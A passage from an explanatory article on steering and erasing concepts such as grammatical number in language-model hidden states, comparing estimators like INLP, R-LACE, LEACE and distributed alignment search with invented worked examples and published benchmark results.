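# Steering a language model's next word by editing concept subspaces, and the limits of the method

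## How a hidden state becomes a next word, and what a concept subspace is

A language model takes a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it computes a hidden state, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the text so far. The text determines some properties of the next word. For example, a present-tense English verb after "The kids" has to be plural. Researchers call a property like this, with a few possible values, a concept. If the hidden state encodes a concept along only a few directions, those directions together form the concept subspace. Researchers can then delete or replace the information along those directions and see how the choice of word changes.

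People make such edits to test what a model uses and to control what it writes. The test is useful because a hidden state can hold information that doesn't affect the output. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept off hidden states, shows only that the information is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish presence from use and note that probing alone cannot establish use. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, studied BERT, a model that fills in a masked word in a sentence, and found that every layer held information about whether a word was inside a relative clause. However, only edits in the middle layers changed the verb's number in the way English grammar predicts. In an example of control, Guerner, Liu and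 colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, could make a model prefer a singular or a plural English verb by editing a single direction, but the same procedure failed for grammatical gender in French.

### From text to hidden state to word

The models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and keep one vector for each position in the text. Each vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates (768 in the base version of BERT). It starts as a stored representation of the word at that position, combined with a code for the position, and every layer adds something to it. An attention block computes its addition from the vectors at several positions, while a feed-forward block, or MLP, uses only the vector at that position. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus all the blocks' additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream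 and usually trace the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The term "hidden state" on its own means the vector at the last position after the last layer, written h.

Each word w in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, e_w, with as many coordinates as h. (The vocabulary really consists of tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words; Guerner and colleagues call them all words for simplicity.) The model scores a word by taking the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, that is, by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The score is the word's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

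P(w) = exp(e_w · h) / Σ_u exp(e_u · h),

where u runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one word's probability by another's cancels the total and leaves exp((e_w − e_u) · h), so only differences between logits matter. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability at all, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also makes.

Real models depart from the formula in small ways. Some add a fixed bias to each logit, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions. This is harmless here because an edit doesn't change the bias. The standard design that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes also has a layer normalisation, which rescales the vector, between the last layer and the word vectors. For the formula to hold exactly, h has to be the normalised vector. Editing the vector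 just before normalisation also changes how much it is rescaled, which can change every logit.

### The linear subspace hypothesis

The idea that a concept has its own directions comes from work on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles with an earlier algorithm, word2vec. In these vectors, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". It is also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker", which worried them. They took ten gendered pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, and looked for a direction shared by the ten differences.

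The ten differences were not parallel, partly because the words in a pair can differ in more than gender. "Grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb (one can grandfather a regulation). Still, a single direction accounted for most of the variance among the ten, and the share of variance fell much more sharply from that direction to the next than it does for random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as the gender direction g. They split each word vector w into a part along g, (w · g)g, and a remainder. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they kept only the remainder, rescaled to length one.

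Gender, or any other concept, may not fit into a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, called this fit an untested assumption of the 2016 method, named it the "linear subspace hypothesis" and tested it. They built five non-linear versions of the method, which can also remove curved structure, and compared these and mixtures of them with the linear original. They measured gender associations, stereotypes about professions and how well the vectors still captured similarity of meaning. The non-linear versions performed about the same as the linear one. This is decent evidence that the hypothesis holds for those vectors, as far as those tests can detect bias. But Vargas and Cotterell also cite later studies in which gender bias remained after the linear removal.

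Hidden states differ from word embeddings because the model computes a new hidden state for every text. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the idea of a concept subspace from gender bias to any concept that linear methods might recover from a representation. Guerner and colleagues then state the hypothesis that, in a language model, all the information about a concept such as verb number lies in a linear subspace of the space of hidden states.

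The word "all" makes this a strong hypothesis, and how far it holds probably depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples to the related claim that models represent every feature as a single direction. One is that days of the week form a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A circle still fits in a plane, so this example counts against one-dimensional concepts but not against linear subspaces. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The weaker claim that *some* features are linear is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. It seems right to read the evidence on number and gender the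 same way.

The definitions themselves are short. Guerner and colleagues give the concept subspace one dimension fewer than the concept has values, so singular and plural need one direction. Let v be a vector of length one along it; researchers estimate v from example texts. The part of h that lies along v is (v · h)v. The remainder, h − (v · h)v, lies in the non-concept subspace, which contains all the directions at right angles to v. Write P for the matrix that takes h to this remainder, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Then

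h = Ph + (I − P)h,

where Ph is the non-concept part and (I − P)h = (v · h)v is the concept part. P is an orthogonal projection. In algebraic terms it is symmetric and applying it twice does the same as applying it once (P² = P); in geometric terms, Ph is the point of the non-concept subspace nearest to h. For a concept with several directions, at right angles to one another, the concept part is the sum of the parts along each.

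### What removing a direction does to the logits

Erasure in its simplest form replaces h with Ph. Since Ph = h − (v · h)v, the new logit of word w is

e_w · Ph = e_w · h − (v · h)(v · e_w),

and the logit has changed by

−(v · h)(v · e_w).

The factor v · h measures how far the hidden state lies along the concept direction, and it is the same for every word. The factor v · e_w measures how far the word's vector lies along that direction. A word whose vector is at right angles to v keeps exactly the same logit. The logit of every other word changes, including words a linguist would consider unrelated to the concept. Overwriting sets the coordinate along v to some value c instead of zero, which changes the logit by (c − v · h)(v · e_w).

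An edit at an earlier layer has no formula this simple, because it also changes what the later layers add to the residual stream. If someone removed v halfway up the stack and those additions stayed the same, the logit would change by the same product as before, with the halfway vector in place of h. But the later layers take the edited vector as their input. Attention weighs positions with its own softmax, the feed-forward blocks are non-linear, and normalisation rescales the vector between them. Attention can also bring the concept back from an unedited position, such as that of the word "kids". The only way to find out the effect is to run the remaining layers, as Ravfogel and colleagues did in BERT, altering one layer at a time.

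According to Lee and colleagues, the theoretical guarantees based on the softmax formula cover only the last layer, whereas experimenters keep finding that linear probes and edits work best in the middle layers. They list the reason as an open problem. We can calculate the effect of editing the final hidden state exactly, but that layer may not be where the concept is most cleanly linear.

### A four-word example

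The numbers in this example are invented, but the layout follows a drawing by Guerner and colleagues. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first encodes the lemma, the dictionary form of the verb ("walk" or "go"), and the second encodes grammatical number, positive for singular and negative for plural. The vocabulary has four words, and the text "The kids" produces h = (1, −1.5). The vector for "walk" is (2, −1), so its logit is 1 × 2 + (−1.5) × (−1) = 3.5.

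| Word | Word vector | Logit | Probability | Probability with number erased | Probability with number set to +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 4.7% | 49.1% | 93.5% |
| walk | (2, −1) | 3.5 | 93.5% | 49.1% | 4.7% |
| goes | (−2, 1) | −3.5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| go | (−2, −1) | −0.5 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The concept direction is v = (0, 1), so v · h = −1.5. Erasing number lowers the logit of "walk" by 1.5 and raises that of "walks" by 1.5, so both become 2. Setting the number coordinate to +1.5 instead swaps the logits of the two forms of each verb. Before and after either edit, "walk" and "walks" together hold 98.2% of the probability. Their combined share cannot change in this example because each logit is the sum of a lemma term and a number term, and both lemmas have the same two number forms. The number terms therefore cancel, leaving e² / (e² + e⁻²). *The Lattice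 Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this behaviour in its definition of a linear concept, under which moving the hidden state along one attribute's direction should leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged.

A word's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Suppose the vocabulary also contains the adverb "quietly", with the vector (1, −0.5). An adverb has no number, but this one leans slightly towards the plural side, perhaps because of the texts the model learned from. Its probability is 14.0% in the unedited model and 3.5% when number is set to +1.5. Erasing number also lowers its logit, from 1.75 to 1, but raises its probability to 15.3% because the logit of "walk" drops further. The formula gives only the changes in logits, so one has to apply the softmax again to find the new probabilities.

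The example also depends on its two axes being at right angles, which the next-word probabilities do not determine. If we replace each hidden state (x, y) in the four-word model with (x + y, y) and each word vector (a, b) with (a, b − a), every dot product stays the same, so the model gives the same probabilities for every text. But the shift in the hidden state that changes only number now points along (1, 1). Projecting that direction away does not erase number, since it leaves "walk" at 71.8% and "walks" at 26.4%. Projecting away the direction in which the vectors of "walks" and "walk" differ, which is still (0, 1), makes the two forms equally likely, but their combined probability falls from 98.2% to 11.9%.

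Yao and colleagues explain that a displacement added to a hidden state and a probe applied to it change differently when the coordinates change, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Treating one as the other takes an extra assumption about lengths and angles. In the table's coordinates the two directions coincide, so an orthogonal projection separates the concept cleanly. They may not coincide in a trained model, so whether the projection works there has to be tested by experiment.

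### The forced choice

Experimenters usually score an edit to grammar with a forced choice. They give the model the beginning of a sentence and compare the probabilities of two forms, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. After "The kids", "walk" should be more probable than "walks". Unedited language models came close to perfect accuracy on this task in work by Goldberg (2019), cited by Guerner and colleagues. Guerner and colleagues test grammatical number on Wikipedia sentences, pairing each context with the verb that actually follows and the same verb in the other number. If the original verb is singular and the edit is meant to impose the plural, the edit succeeds when the plural form gets the higher probability. When a form takes several tokens, they edit the hidden state only for the first, and the model scores the rest as usual.

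For sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is/are happy", Ravfogel and colleagues divide the probability of the wrong verb form by the combined probability of both forms. This error probability reflects how strongly the model prefers one form, which a count of how often the right form is more probable would miss. In the four-word example, with "walk" as the right form and "walks" as the wrong one, the error probability is 4.7% before any edit, 50% after erasure and 95.3% after the overwrite.

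Either way, the score depends only on the two logits. An edit that reversed the order of "walk" and "walks" would pass even if it lowered both probabilities to one in a million. The overwrite in the five-word vocabulary would also pass, and the score would not reflect the drop in "quietly" from 14.0% to 3.5%.

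## How the concept subspace is estimated

Nothing in a trained model labels its number direction, so researchers have to estimate v from examples. They run the model on many sentence beginnings, save the hidden state for each one and label it with the value of the concept. Guerner and colleagues use Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues compiled in 2016. For French gender, they use adjectives from three treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated sentences.

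Different estimators can produce quite different directions from the same labelled states, mainly when the concept is correlated with another property in the examples. An invented data set on the two axes of the four-word example illustrates this. The lemma coordinate is +1 before a form of "walk" and −1 before a form of "go", and the number coordinate is +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The two lemmas are equally common, as are singular and plural, but "go" is singular 80% of the time and "walk" only 20%.

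| Next word | Hidden state (lemma, number) | Share of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| walks | (1, 1) | 10% |
| walk | (1, −1) | 40% |
| goes | (−1, 1) | 40% |
| go | (−1, −1) | 10% |

### The difference of class means

The simplest estimate subtracts the average plural state from the average singular state:

δ = μ_singular − μ_plural.

Dividing δ by its length gives v. In the example, the two averages are (−0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1), so their difference δ is (−1.2, 2), which points 31 degrees away from the number axis. Most of the singular states come before "goes", so the averages differ in lemma as well as number.

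*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, proves that a linear edit hides a two-valued concept from linear probes (in a sense defined below) exactly when it sends δ, the difference between the class means, to zero. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) accordingly treats the line along δ as the whole subspace of such a concept. A concept with more than two values has more differences between class means, and an edit has to send all of them to zero.

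### INLP

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, starts from a probe instead of from averages. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to tell singular from plural states.
2. Project the probe's weight vector out of every state.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states and repeat, until the probe does no better than guessing the more common class.

The estimated concept subspace consists of all the directions removed along the way.

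In the example, a probe that minimises squared error puts all its weight on the number coordinate, since that coordinate predicts number perfectly. Its direction is (0, 1), the true number axis, so the first round of INLP makes the states of "walk" and "walks" identical and leaves the lemma unchanged. But the lemma alone still predicts number with 80% accuracy, so the second probe uses the lemma, and the second round removes it too, leaving neither coordinate.

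*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* argues that the number of rounds should not be read as the number of dimensions the model gives to the concept, because the count can change when the same information appears in different coordinates. In the example, if we first rescale the states so that the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe's direction coincides with the mean difference, and one round is enough.

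In real models, the extra rounds can remove a large share of the dimensions. *LEACE* reports an experiment on part of speech in BERT, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still beat the majority guess. LEACE removed 17. INLP damaged the model's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on part of speech. I trust the LEACE result more, because removing 360 dimensions could do harm whatever they encode. The experiment's control removed only 18 random directions, so it doesn't show how much of INLP's effect came from the number of dimensions removed.

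Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), cited in *LEACE*, also show in theory and in experiments that INLP damages useful parts of the vector that are at right angles to the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer) likewise finds that INLP makes random changes to the states. It proposes replacing INLP with LEACE or with mean projection, which removes δ by orthogonal projection.

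### R-LACE

The method R-LACE comes from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. It removes a fixed number of directions in one go instead of adding them round by round. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor that tries to recover the concept and a linear edit that tries to prevent this. In symbols, R-LACE looks for

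max over P, min over θ, of the average loss of probe θ on Ph,

where P is an orthogonal projection of fixed rank and the loss is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right answer. Training alternates between the two sides. The probe improves on the current P, then P changes to make the probe worse.

When a concept has two values and only one direction is removed, *LEACE* proves that the probe can do no better than a constant guess only if P removes the mean difference δ. A perfect run of R-LACE would therefore return δ, so the game is a slow way to compute it, and actual runs only come close. Guerner and colleagues found the game unstable and had to tune its settings extensively, especially for a one-dimensional subspace. They report results over three random starts. *LEACE* compared the methods at removing gender from BERT's representations of short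 biographies. R-LACE brought accuracy near chance with a small edit, while INLP did not. LEACE reached chance and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

### LEACE

LEACE stands for "least-squares concept erasure". Among all the edits that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant, and that hide the concept from linear probes, it picks the one that changes the states least on average. "Least" means the smallest mean squared distance between the edited and the original states. The solution needs no training, only averages and covariances:

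r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the states and W is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix Σ. W⁺ undoes the whitening (it is a pseudoinverse, which also works when the states don't vary in every direction). Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept labels. Reading the formula from right to left, LEACE

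1. subtracts the mean from h;
2. whitens the result, so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated;
3. keeps only the part that covaries with the concept;
4. undoes the whitening;
5. subtracts what it has found from the original h.

For a two-valued concept, step 3 keeps a single direction, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE then removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates. If Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

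r(h) = h − [u · (h − μ) / (u · δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE measures how far a state lies towards singular along one direction, u, and then moves the state along another, δ. Whitening makes u give less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot, and it corrects for correlations between directions. In the invented data, u is (0, 2), so LEACE measures number along the number axis alone, like the first INLP probe. But it then moves the state along δ, which is (−1.2, 2), so the lemma coordinate changes too. A state (L, N) ends up at (L + 0.6N, 0).

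An oblique projection moves points along a line that isn't at right angles to the space where they land. Its matrix P still satisfies P² = P but is no longer symmetric. To hide the concept, an edit must send δ to zero, but the space where the other points land can vary, and LEACE uses the one that keeps the average movement smallest. Earlier methods assumed that P should be orthogonal, which sends each point to the nearest point of the target space but treats that space as fixed. The two kinds of projection agree if the states vary equally in all directions, because then u and δ are the same vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a similar result, that a common steering edit, when used to delete a concept, is the special case of LEACE for states with mean zero and an identity covariance matrix.

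The table shows the edits applied to the invented data. The last column refers to the average singular and average plural states after the edit.

| Edit | "walk" state, from (1, −1) | "walks" state, from (1, 1) | Mean squared change | Class means equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2.00 | yes |
| δ removed orthogonally | (0.29, 0.18) | (1.18, 0.71) | 1.53 | yes |
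| LEACE | (0.40, 0) | (1.60, 0) | 1.36 | yes |

Adjusting for correlations between directions makes a large difference in practice. *LEACE* compares its method with spectral attribute removal (SAL), a similar earlier method that lacks this adjustment, by removing part of speech at every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL made the model worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.90. Both methods hide part of speech from linear probes, so someone who used only SAL would have attributed much of the damage caused by the method to the loss of part of speech.

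### The orthogonal P of Guerner and colleagues

The framework of Guerner and colleagues assumes that P is an orthogonal projection. The 2023 version of their study gets P from R-LACE, which considers only orthogonal projections, so the assumption holds. The March 2025 revision gets P from LEACE, which normally returns an oblique projection, but the revision doesn't explain how this projection becomes orthogonal.

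One can easily take δ, the direction that LEACE sends to zero, and project it away at right angles, though they may not have done so. The concept remains hidden from linear probes, because the theorem only restricts what the edit sends to zero. The average change is larger, at 1.53 instead of 1.36 in the invented data. The subspace is then also the one that a perfect run of R-LACE would find, so I don't think the gap in the description undermines their results. But anyone who repeats the study should say which projection they used, since the two leave the model with different vectors.

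### What "no linear probe beats a constant guess" guarantees

*LEACE* calls a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A constant guess ignores the hidden state and always gives the same answer, such as "singular with probability 50%". The condition must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy normally used to train probes. The central theorem is that a concept is linearly guarded if and only if the mean hidden state is the same for every class. This is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of the hidden state and every concept label.

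The first half of the proof assumes that the classes share a mean. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so its average output is the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average output. A predictor that always gave this shared output would therefore do at least as well. The second half assumes that a constant guess is already the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. No small change to the weights can then reduce the loss, so the derivatives with respect to the weights are zero, which is possible only if the class means are equal.

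The guarantee applies to expected loss, not accuracy. After LEACE, the four states in the invented data lie on a line, at 1.6 for "walks", 0.4 for "walk", −0.4 for "goes" and −1.6 for "go". Both classes have mean zero, so a logistic probe trained on these points will learn to ignore the coordinate. Yet the linear rule "plural if the coordinate is positive" classifies "walk" and "goes" correctly and is right 80% of the time. Training with a convex loss would not find this rule, because the loss heavily penalizes its errors on the two outlying points, "walks" and "go".

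*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that equal class means don't force AUROC (the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other) down to 0.5. In the invented data, it is 0.64 after LEACE. A curved rule recovers number perfectly, since the four states remain distinct. The section on removing the concept discusses whether non-linear erasure can prevent this. The means are exactly equal only on the examples used in the estimate, and may differ on new texts or texts of another kind.

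### When another property gives the concept away

The second round of INLP removed the lemma because the lemma was a clue to number. This is a general problem for erasure, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma raised in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). Guerner and colleagues adapt it into an extreme invented case:

| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
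| singular | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| plural | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes", and that an edit removes exactly the axis that encodes number. The edit leaves the lemma coordinate intact, as it should, but number can still be inferred from the lemma, since "go" is always singular. The edited states therefore still contain all the information about number, which is 0.88 bits, the uncertainty of a choice with odds of 70 to 30. Measured by how much of this information it removes, the correct edit has achieved nothing.

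Guerner and colleagues conclude that a method that must reach zero would have to remove the entire space. If each verb has just one hidden state, removing only the diagonal line that joins the two states would be enough, but this would also erase the lemma along with number, because the two states become identical. The mean difference and LEACE both do this.

I think the most important limitation of the methods so far is that they are designed to make the concept unpredictable from the hidden state, whereas an experimenter who wants to change "walk" to "walks" needs the direction the model uses for number. The two goals coincide when nothing else in the examples predicts the concept. Otherwise, success at one can mean failure at the other. In the first line of the table of edits, for example, one round of INLP isolated number perfectly but failed the test of equal means.

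Guerner and colleagues respond by changing the measure so that it treats the concept part and the rest of the state as independent, as described in the next section. Another option is to change the examples so that every verb occurs equally often in the singular and the plural. In the invented data, δ would then be (0, 2), exactly along the number axis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts the usual requirement with one that applies within each stratum of a task. If each lemma were a stratum here, "walks" would be compared only with "walk" and "goes" only with "go", which again gives (0, 2). This approach needs labels for the correlated property, and it can't help with Guerner's table, where no lemma occurs in both the singular and the plural.

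*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE as a method that keeps the guarantee of LEACE and also preserves the covariance between the states and a second label. In the invented data, that label could be the lemma. But with only two coordinates, SPLINCE could only stretch what LEACE leaves behind, and it would still merge lemma and number into the single quantity L + 0.6N. It is less constrained in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

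French gender may be closer to Guerner's table than English number is. Most English nouns can be singular or plural, but most French nouns have only one gender, so a hidden state that identifies the noun also reveals the gender that an adjective will need. This could tilt an estimated gender direction towards particular nouns, but I know of no test of whether it explains why the French edits failed.

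### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a classifier and looks for the direction whose editing changes the model's next word. It learns from pairs of texts. In an example from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, the base text is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source text is "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Write h_b and h_s for the vectors that the model computes from them at some layer and position. For a direction a of length one, the edit is

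h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a.

This is the overwriting edit from the previous section, with the new coordinate taken from the source text. DAS initializes a at random, makes the edit, runs the rest of the model and measures the probability of "are". It then adjusts a by gradient descent to raise this probability, keeping the model's weights fixed.

For a single pair of texts at the final hidden state, we can work out which direction this favours. Let Δh = h_s − h_b, and let Δe be the vector of "are" minus the vector of "is". By the logit formula, the edit shifts the log odds of "are" against "is" by

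(a · Δh)(a · Δe).

The first factor is large when the two hidden states differ strongly along the direction a, and the second is large when the two word vectors do. The product is largest when a bisects the angle θ between Δh and Δe, and the shift is then |Δh| |Δe| (1 + cos θ)/2. An edit along Δh itself, which is the mean difference when there is only one pair, gives a shift of |Δh| |Δe| cos θ. Replacing the whole hidden state with the one from the source text gives the same shift.

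The search can therefore find an edit with a larger effect than a complete swap. If cos θ is 0.2, the edit is three times as strong as giving the model the other sentence, though there is no such simple formula for earlier layers. This should make one suspicious of large effects. Training on many pairs limits the excess, because a single direction a has to work for all of them. But the training objective rewards large effects and doesn't penalise directions the model doesn't normally use.

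### Ranking the estimators by their effect

Arora and colleagues built a benchmark to compare estimators by how their edits affect the next word. Of its 29 English tasks, they adapted 28 from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests, and added a new one on gender agreement. Besides verb number, the tasks cover topics such as whether a negated subject makes "any" acceptable later in the sentence. They used nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

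For each task, they estimated a direction at every layer and in each part of the sentence from 400 examples, then tested it on another 100. Every method used the same edit as DAS, so only the direction differed. Their score is the log odds-ratio, which measures how much the edit shifts the log odds from the base text's word to the source text's word. They took the score for the best part of the sentence at each layer and averaged these scores over layers and tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and 3.66 (with natural logarithms) means the odds change by a factor of about 39.

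To find out how much of an effect comes from the flexibility of the method, they also replaced the two expected words with "dog" and "give", which have nothing to do with the grammar, and measured the effect again. They define selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control task.

| Method | Effect, 14M | Effect, 1B | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 14M | Selectivity, 1B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
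|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 | 1.84 | 3.34 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 | 1.24 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

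DAS has by far the largest effect in every model, followed by the probe and the mean difference. The two methods that ignore the labels have smaller effects. PCA takes the direction of greatest variance, while k-means sorts the states into two clusters and takes the difference between their centres. DAS leads on selectivity only in the three smallest models, in one of them by 2.87 to 2.86, and the probe leads from 160 million parameters upwards. Even the mean difference is more selective than DAS in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

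The poor result of LDA (linear discriminant analysis) is surprising at first, because its direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is the u of the LEACE formula. One likely reason is that 400 examples are too few to estimate the covariances of a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Another is that the benchmark uses the same direction to read the state and to change it, whereas LEACE reads along u and moves the state along δ. Arora and colleagues did not test LEACE, R-LACE or INLP, and the LDA result does not show that LEACE would do badly. However, estimating LEACE from so few examples would raise the same problem with Σ. *LEACE* used about 4.2 million tokens for its experiments on part of speech in language models.

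*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) compares a wider range of methods. It scores an edit on completeness, how thoroughly it changes the target property, and on selectivity, which here means how little it disturbs other properties. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit must do well on both to score well. Every method tested showed a trade-off between them. The more complete and reliable methods also had a greater effect on the model's behaviour, and non-linear edits were almost always more reliable than linear ones. This last result is a reason for some caution about the idea of a linear concept subspace, even though linear edits are easier to analyse.

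### Can the search find a pathway that the model doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) turned the suspicion about DAS into a specific objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They point out that a direction can combine two parts, neither of which controls the output when the model runs normally. One part varies with the concept but doesn't influence the output. The other can influence the output but is dormant, meaning that it stays the same whatever the concept's value. Because the first part varies with the concept, an edit along their sum also changes the second part, which changes the output. The edit then appears to have found the model's own representation of the concept, when it has actually activated a normally dormant pathway.

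The formula for the final hidden state gives an example of this. Suppose Δh and Δe are at right angles. The difference between the two states then doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are", so an edit along Δh doesn't change the log odds. An edit along Δe doesn't change them either, because the two states have the same coordinate in that direction. But an edit along the direction halfway between Δh and Δe shifts the log odds by half of |Δh| |Δe|. In a full model, this can happen inside a single component while the actual choice of verb depends on information elsewhere.

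Makelov and colleagues report such directions in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, and in the recall of facts. They also present a direction from the first task that does match what earlier analysis of the model had found. They ask for evidence beyond the change in the output, but they don't reject subspace edits altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that everyone would consider good can also meet it. A network may spread a concept over many coordinates, some of which have no influence on the output, so a sensible direction can include a part that has no influence. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

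The reply seems right that a part without influence proves little by itself, but the experiments of Arora and colleagues suggest that the worry is about more than definitions. DAS found some effect even in a newly initialised Pythia model that had learned no grammar. In the trained model with a billion parameters, though, DAS and the probe identified largely the same parts of the sentence as important at each layer, which is hard to explain if DAS had only been finding dormant routes. For a direction learned by DAS, I would want to see that it has little effect on unrelated words, that it works on sentences unlike those in its training set, and that the edited state has coordinates the model also produces on ordinary text.

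## How to measure whether the subspace holds the concept and only the concept

An edit can make number undetectable to every linear probe without finding the direction that the model uses for number. In the invented data, the mean difference δ passed the probe test even though it mixed number with the lemma. Guerner and colleagues therefore score a subspace by its effect on the model's next-word probabilities instead of using probes. They measure how much of the concept the subspace holds and, separately, how much other information it holds.

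### Mutual information without a probe

Their scores use mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty. If the hidden state settles whether the next verb is singular or plural, it provides the whole bit. If it only makes one number 88% likely, 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.47 bits. Independent quantities have a mutual information of zero. In symbols, with C for the number of the next word and H for the hidden state,

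I(C; H) = Σ p(c, h) log [p(c, h) / (p(c) p(h))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a number and a hidden state.

Earlier studies estimated such quantities with a probe, so the results depended on the kind of probe. After LEACE, for example, a linear probe could not recover the concept from the four states, although a nonlinear probe could recover it fully. Guerner and colleagues instead use the softmax, which gives every word a probability. They add up the probabilities of all singular verb forms, and separately those of all plural forms, to measure how likely each grammatical number is given a hidden state. They made the lists of forms by tagging Wikipedia with spaCy, a language-processing library, and matching pairs such as "walks" and "walk". They take the hidden states from text the model generates.

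The measure of information about number includes only the listed singular and plural verbs. After most texts, other words are far more likely than these verbs, and including them would make erasure look trivially easy. The scores therefore describe the choice between singular and plural when a listed verb comes next.

A second quantity, I(X; H | C), is the information that the hidden state H provides about the next word X once the grammatical number C of X is known. For example, a singular verb may still be "walks" or "goes". The other words do count here, and Guerner and colleagues include a random sample of 3,000 of them.

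Mutual information doesn't depend on which grammatical number goes with which hidden state, so a model that always chose the wrong verb form would score as high as one that always chose the right form. The measure can show that a direction controls number, but a test such as the forced choice is needed to show that an edit produces the intended number.

### Pairing the two parts at random

In the extreme example from the previous section, each verb occurs in only one number, so removing the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of ordinary mutual information in place. To break the link between lemma and number, Guerner and colleagues take the non-concept part of one hidden state, h⊥, and the concept part of another, h∥, and draw the two independently:

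q(h⊥, h∥) = p(h⊥) p(h∥).

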